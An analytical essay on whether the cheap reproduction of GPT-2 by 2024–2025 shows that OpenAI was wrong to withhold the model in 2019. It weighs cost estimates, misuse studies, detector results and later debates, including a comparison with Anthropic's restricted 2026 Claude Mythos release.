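The rate may be specific to small models. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much more computation the models needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together by less than a factor of 10. An earlier study had estimated the gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes that save more computation as models grow. The larger was the switch to the transformer,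 the type of network GPT-2 already used. The fall in the price of training GPT-2 is therefore a poor guide to how quickly much larger models get cheaper to train.

### What the prices leave out

Each of these prices covers only the computing for one successful run. Most such estimates, including those in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, have the same limitation. One reply in the 2019 Hacker News thread suggested multiplying $43,000 by 10 or even 100 to cover the trial runs needed to find good settings. That was a guess, but trial runs do add up. Even the seven identical runs Karpathy used to check one nanochat record would have cost about $340 at $24 an hour, while the result is listed at $48.

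Labour costs far more. METR (2026) estimated in July that people had put about 1,650 hours into the speedrun's successful entries, worth roughly $250,000 at $150 an hour. The estimate is rough, because METR had an AI model judge the hours from the code and then corrected its answers using what two contributors remembered about six entries. Both contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing.

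Anyone who downloads nanochat today gets that work and the research behind it for free. The speedrun gives some idea of how much this is worth. Each 1% gain in speed took about $200 of labour early on, when entries mostly borrowed known techniques, and about $2,500 later, when competitors had to find more of the improvements themselves. A team in 2019 could borrow much less. It had Grover's code from that spring, but not Muon, the training settings in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper or a ready-made dataset like FineWeb-Edu. With $672 it could have rented 32 devices like those OpenAI used for just over two and a half hours.

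## Does cheap reproduction show that withholding GPT-2 was unwarranted?

Few people have argued directly from the price of retraining GPT-2 to a verdict on OpenAI's decision. The most prominent is Jack Clark, who helped make the decision. He had moved to Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, by the time he published the essay *GPT-2 five years later* on 3 June 2024. In it, he asked what OpenAI would have achieved even if it had managed to severely restrict models like GPT-2. He thought the effort would have been hopeless, because nobody can control a technology that gets "more than a hundred times cheaper to do in half a decade".

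### Clark's arithmetic

Clark took a public estimate of $50,000 for training GPT-2 in 2019 and doubled it to be conservative. For 2024 he used $250, which he called "napkin math", and doubled that too. By these figures, the price fell from $100,000 to $500. The ratio is 200 with or without the doubling, so the doubling doesn't affect his argument.

Clark did not explain where the $250 came from. He may have scaled it up from Karpathy's $20 run of GPT-2 (124M), which was six days old. The largest GPT-2 model has 12.5 times as many parameters, and 12.5 × $20 is $250. If so, he assumed that the larger model would train on the same 10 billion tokens. Karpathy used 33.6 billion when he trained it that July, and paid $672. That is 74 times less than Clark's $50,000, so the price had not yet dropped a hundredfold when Clark wrote. It had by October 2025, when Karpathy released nanochat.

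*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), a short note on Clark's essay, came closest to using Karpathy's runs directly. It described OpenAI's decision and added in brackets that people could now train a "GPT-2 class" model for around $20. That was the cost of training GPT-2 (124M), which OpenAI never withheld. Willison's other remark, that much larger models were openly available, was more relevant.

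*Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026), a post on the small blog gu-log, sets Karpathy's later price of about $73 beside the phrase "too dangerous to release". It presents the contrast as funny but does not base an argument on it. Karpathy appears not to have published an opinion on OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* he wrote that OpenAI "released" GPT-2 in February 2019, though it released only the smallest model then.

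The low cost of reproducing GPT-2 in 2024 does not by itself show that withholding it in 2019 was a mistake. A critic also has to show that OpenAI could not have kept control of the model, that holding it back for nine months achieved nothing, or that the model was harmless.

### Could OpenAI have kept control?

Karpathy's run is good evidence that OpenAI could not have kept GPT-2 (1.5B) to itself permanently. By July 2024, anyone with $672, the right skills and his code could have trained a comparable model. This supports Clark's main point, which was about policy in 2024. He had come to doubt proposals such as licences for developing AI and rules that make large open models harder to release. He warned that governments seldom give back powers, so a rule based on a mistaken forecast could last much longer than the forecast.

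However, OpenAI did not try to withhold GPT-2 permanently, and it had lifted the restriction more than four years before Karpathy's run. Even if OpenAI had never released the weights, its control would have ended in August 2019, when the Brown students published their copy.

Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, estimates that the computing to reproduce GPT-2 in 2019 would have cost $25,000 to $50,000. Many companies and university laboratories could have paid that, though most individuals could not.

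### What did the nine months achieve?

Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success". He estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to GPT-2 (1.5B). An assistant professor at New York University had told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results "within a month or two". Several groups reproduced GPT-2 during those months, but not all published.

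The delay before others released similar models depended on developers' choices as much as on cost, and some developers held back because OpenAI had. Grover's developers released their models in stages, and Hugging Face kept some of its language models private. Solaiman and colleagues report that Connor Leahy planned to publish his reproduction of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

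Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, made an objection that does fit the conditions of 2019. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), she said a staged release was not particularly useful for GPT-2 because the work was "very easily replicable", though it might still set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute that helped develop Grover, also praised the gradual process but questioned "all the fanfare".

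OpenAI wanted to set a precedent, and a senior member told Shevlane that withholding the model was partly symbolic. The staff were also in a hurry, because they expected Google to publish similar work in the usual way, and there would be little left to withhold if Google did so first. In January 2019, Google researchers had written that a related system might generate "realistic, long articles".

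Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own text. OpenAI's experiments only partly support him. Its best detector used RoBERTa, a language model of a different design that does not generate text, and it worked better than a GPT-2 model of the same size. Training such a detector requires samples of a model's writing rather than its weights, and OpenAI had published samples from all four models in May.

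Cohen had a better case on fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrow collection of text. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one detection method fell to 76%. The Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, found that fine-tuning on extremist writing also made GPT-2's text much harder for Grover's detector to recognize. Outsiders could not run these experiments on the largest model because they didn't have its weights.

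The delay produced useful research but no dependable defence. By November, OpenAI's detector recognized text from the largest model about 95% of the time, which OpenAI said was not accurate enough for the detector to work alone. If 1 article in 100 is machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it will wrongly flag about five human-written articles for every machine-written one it catches.

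### Did withholding provoke the copies?

Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 backfired. If OpenAI had published it, he wrote, "there would have been fewer replications", because fewer people would have wanted to prove the company wrong. His examples of replications are Grover, the Brown students' OpenGPT-2 and Salesforce's CTRL.

This is plausible for OpenGPT-2, since Solaiman and colleagues say the students published it partly to show that replication was feasible. It fits Grover less well, because its developers built it to study fake news and followed OpenAI's cautious approach to release. Salesforce likewise published CTRL with an analysis of the social effects of such models. Clark offers no evidence about what any of these groups would have done otherwise. Google's work also suggests that similar models would have appeared anyway.

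Even if his suspicion is right, it does not show that withholding failed. Had OpenAI published the weights in February, fewer people would have trained copies because everyone could have downloaded the original. For someone worried about misuse, the number of replications matters less than when anyone could first get a full-size model, which withholding delayed from February to August.

### Was the model harmless?

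Whether the delay prevented any harm depends on what people would have done with the model during those months. OpenAI looked for signs of misuse on websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. It sorted possible attackers into three groups: curious or ideological people with few skills, programmers who could build a tool for spam, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments.

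Solaiman and colleagues found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no clear case of people sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. They attributed the talk to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. Professional groups are much harder to monitor, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. It said it could not rule out misuse by such groups.

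For most of this period, the forum users could get only the smaller models, so their inactivity is weak evidence about the largest one. The best evidence comes from the last few months, when the 774M model and the Brown copy were both public and OpenAI still saw no spam or phishing campaigns that used them.

GPT-2's text was good enough to deceive people. In a first experiment at Cornell University, researchers selected the most readable fake continuations of a *New York Times* story. Readers found the selections from the two largest models credible about 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to the real article's, and those from the 355M model credible about 66% of the time.

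The second experiment was closer to mass production because nobody selected the best results. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and similar stray text. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into the credibility scores that OpenAI cited in November. The largest model's lead over the 774M model was not statistically significant, though 19 readers gave the largest model's stories perfect marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model.

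Many readers noticed errors but still rated their story as credible because it sounded plausible. One, however, objected that the story they read described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine might have written the story.

The study used a single news topic, and readers who find a story credible don't necessarily change their opinions or behaviour. But it does suggest that convincing text was not the main thing would-be propagandists lacked. Solaiman and colleagues thought that producing good text consistently still took a lot of human supervision, and they expected more misuse once somebody built an easy public interface.

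Clark's account of the next five years bears this out. He wrote that every misuse OpenAI listed in 2019 did happen, but mostly later than it expected and with much better systems, and that the harm so far had been smaller than it feared. He thinks OpenAI went wrong by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do, when few groups had comparable skills. Abuse spread when tools such as ChatGPT became simple to use. Perhaps the most disruptive use, mass-producing low-grade web pages for money, was not on OpenAI's list. After two years of offering GPT-3 and later models to developers, OpenAI likewise found that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

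GPT-2 (1.5B) seems to have done little damage, even though anyone could download its weights throughout those years. People were probably held back by the work of turning a model into a usable tool and by the limited quality of GPT-2's writing.

### Judging the decision before and after the fact

OpenAI has since described the episode in two quite different ways. One description is in its March 2024 comment on open models to the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and technology. OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had been unsure whether GPT-2 would be useful for phishing and similar abuse, had tried a staged release, and had published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. By this account, the process worked as intended. The comment omitted a reason OpenAI had given in 2019, that determined people could copy the model whether or not it published the weights.

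A year later, OpenAI presented GPT-2 as an example of an approach it had outgrown. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company used to expect human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, and had therefore treated early systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". The original wording seems to have been harsher. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes it as "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". His copy also says that OpenAI "didn't release the model", where the current text has "initially didn't release". *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune on 7 March, quotes the "outsized" version, so OpenAI probably changed the wording within days. Adding "initially" corrected an error, but the judgment on GPT-2 stayed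 much the same.

Miles Brundage objected to that judgment in a reply that TechCrunch printed in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He asked what evidence there was that the caution had been "disproportionate" given what OpenAI knew in 2019. He conceded that, in hindsight, an immediate release "prob. would have been OK", but denied that this would have made it responsible at the time. In his view, releasing the model in stages and publishing lessons at each one was fully consistent with OpenAI's later practice of deploying systems gradually and learning from the results.

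A simple inequality shows where the two ways of judging part. A delay is worthwhile if

p × h × f > c

where p is the probability that someone would seriously misuse the model, h is the harm this would do, f is the share of that harm the delay prevents, and c is what the delay costs researchers and other users. Easy replication lowers f, but only if it is easy during the delay. Karpathy's 2024 price therefore doesn't enter the calculation at all. Hindsight lowers p and h, and OpenAI could not have known either with any confidence in February 2019.

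Clark now thinks that OpenAI ran too few experiments to justify its warnings, and wrote that "strong claims demand strong evidence". For example, OpenAI never tested whether GPT-2 could impersonate people online. Many researchers also doubted that the model was much of an advance. Shevlane quotes a sarcastic tweet about its improvement on one standard test: "0.8 lower than previous sota [state of the art]. So it's dangerous now." By contrast, *OpenAI*, an open letter in the online magazine The Gradient, asked the company to publish the model and, according to TechCrunch, argued that it was too technologically important to hold back.

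Brundage worries about setting the standard of evidence too high. He said OpenAI's post seemed to demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone may act on a concern. His position is compatible with Clark's if the standard depends on what is at stake. OpenAI could end a delay at any time but could never recall published weights, so a short delay needed less evidence than a permanent ban would have. Mowshowitz defends the decision on similar grounds and says the concerns look silly only in hindsight. But he overstates OpenAI's power to reverse course when he says gradual release let it test the model while still able to turn it off, because OpenAI could only cancel the next stage of the release.

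OpenAI's 2024 comment also told the agency that developers should assess a model for catastrophic risks if creating it takes hundreds of millions of dollars or more. OpenAI did not think cheaper models needed such assessments. That rule would have exempted GPT-2 even in 2019, when it was one of the most capable language models in the world, so a threshold in dollars only makes sense for a particular year.

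### The comparison with Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organizations, citing security risks. Journalists immediately recalled GPT-2. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, called this "right out of OpenAI's early playbook", but allowed that the caution might be justified. The Decoder, an AI news site, saw one large difference: this time there was "real evidence", because the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers.

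In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of playing the media again. He pointed out that Clark and Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei had all co-written the GPT-2 announcement. By the time he wrote, Anthropic had put a version of Mythos on general sale. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, the company followed the preview with two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the second of which limits what users can do.

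Marcus is right about the people involved, and a company does gain attention by calling its product dangerous. But Anthropic added restrictions before opening the model to everyone, so the later sale does not show that the April warning was false. GPT-2's mild record is also weak evidence about a model with such different abilities. Anthropic could point to specific flaws in specific programs, while OpenAI had barely tested for the misuse it feared.

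A delay is also more useful against those flaws, because a software company that learns of one before attackers do can repair it, and the repair keeps working after the model becomes public. Nobody had a comparable remedy for convincing fake text in 2019. Anthropic also kept the weights, so it could still change the safeguards or cut off a customer after release, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2.

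The two cases also differ in cost. Two master's students copied GPT-2 within six months on borrowed machines. By 2024 OpenAI said the most capable models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so far fewer groups could copy them. But OpenAI expected even those models' abilities to "eventually proliferate widely", so Anthropic's restrictions probably also just delayed their spread. The value of that delay depends on how many of the flaws people fix in the meantime.
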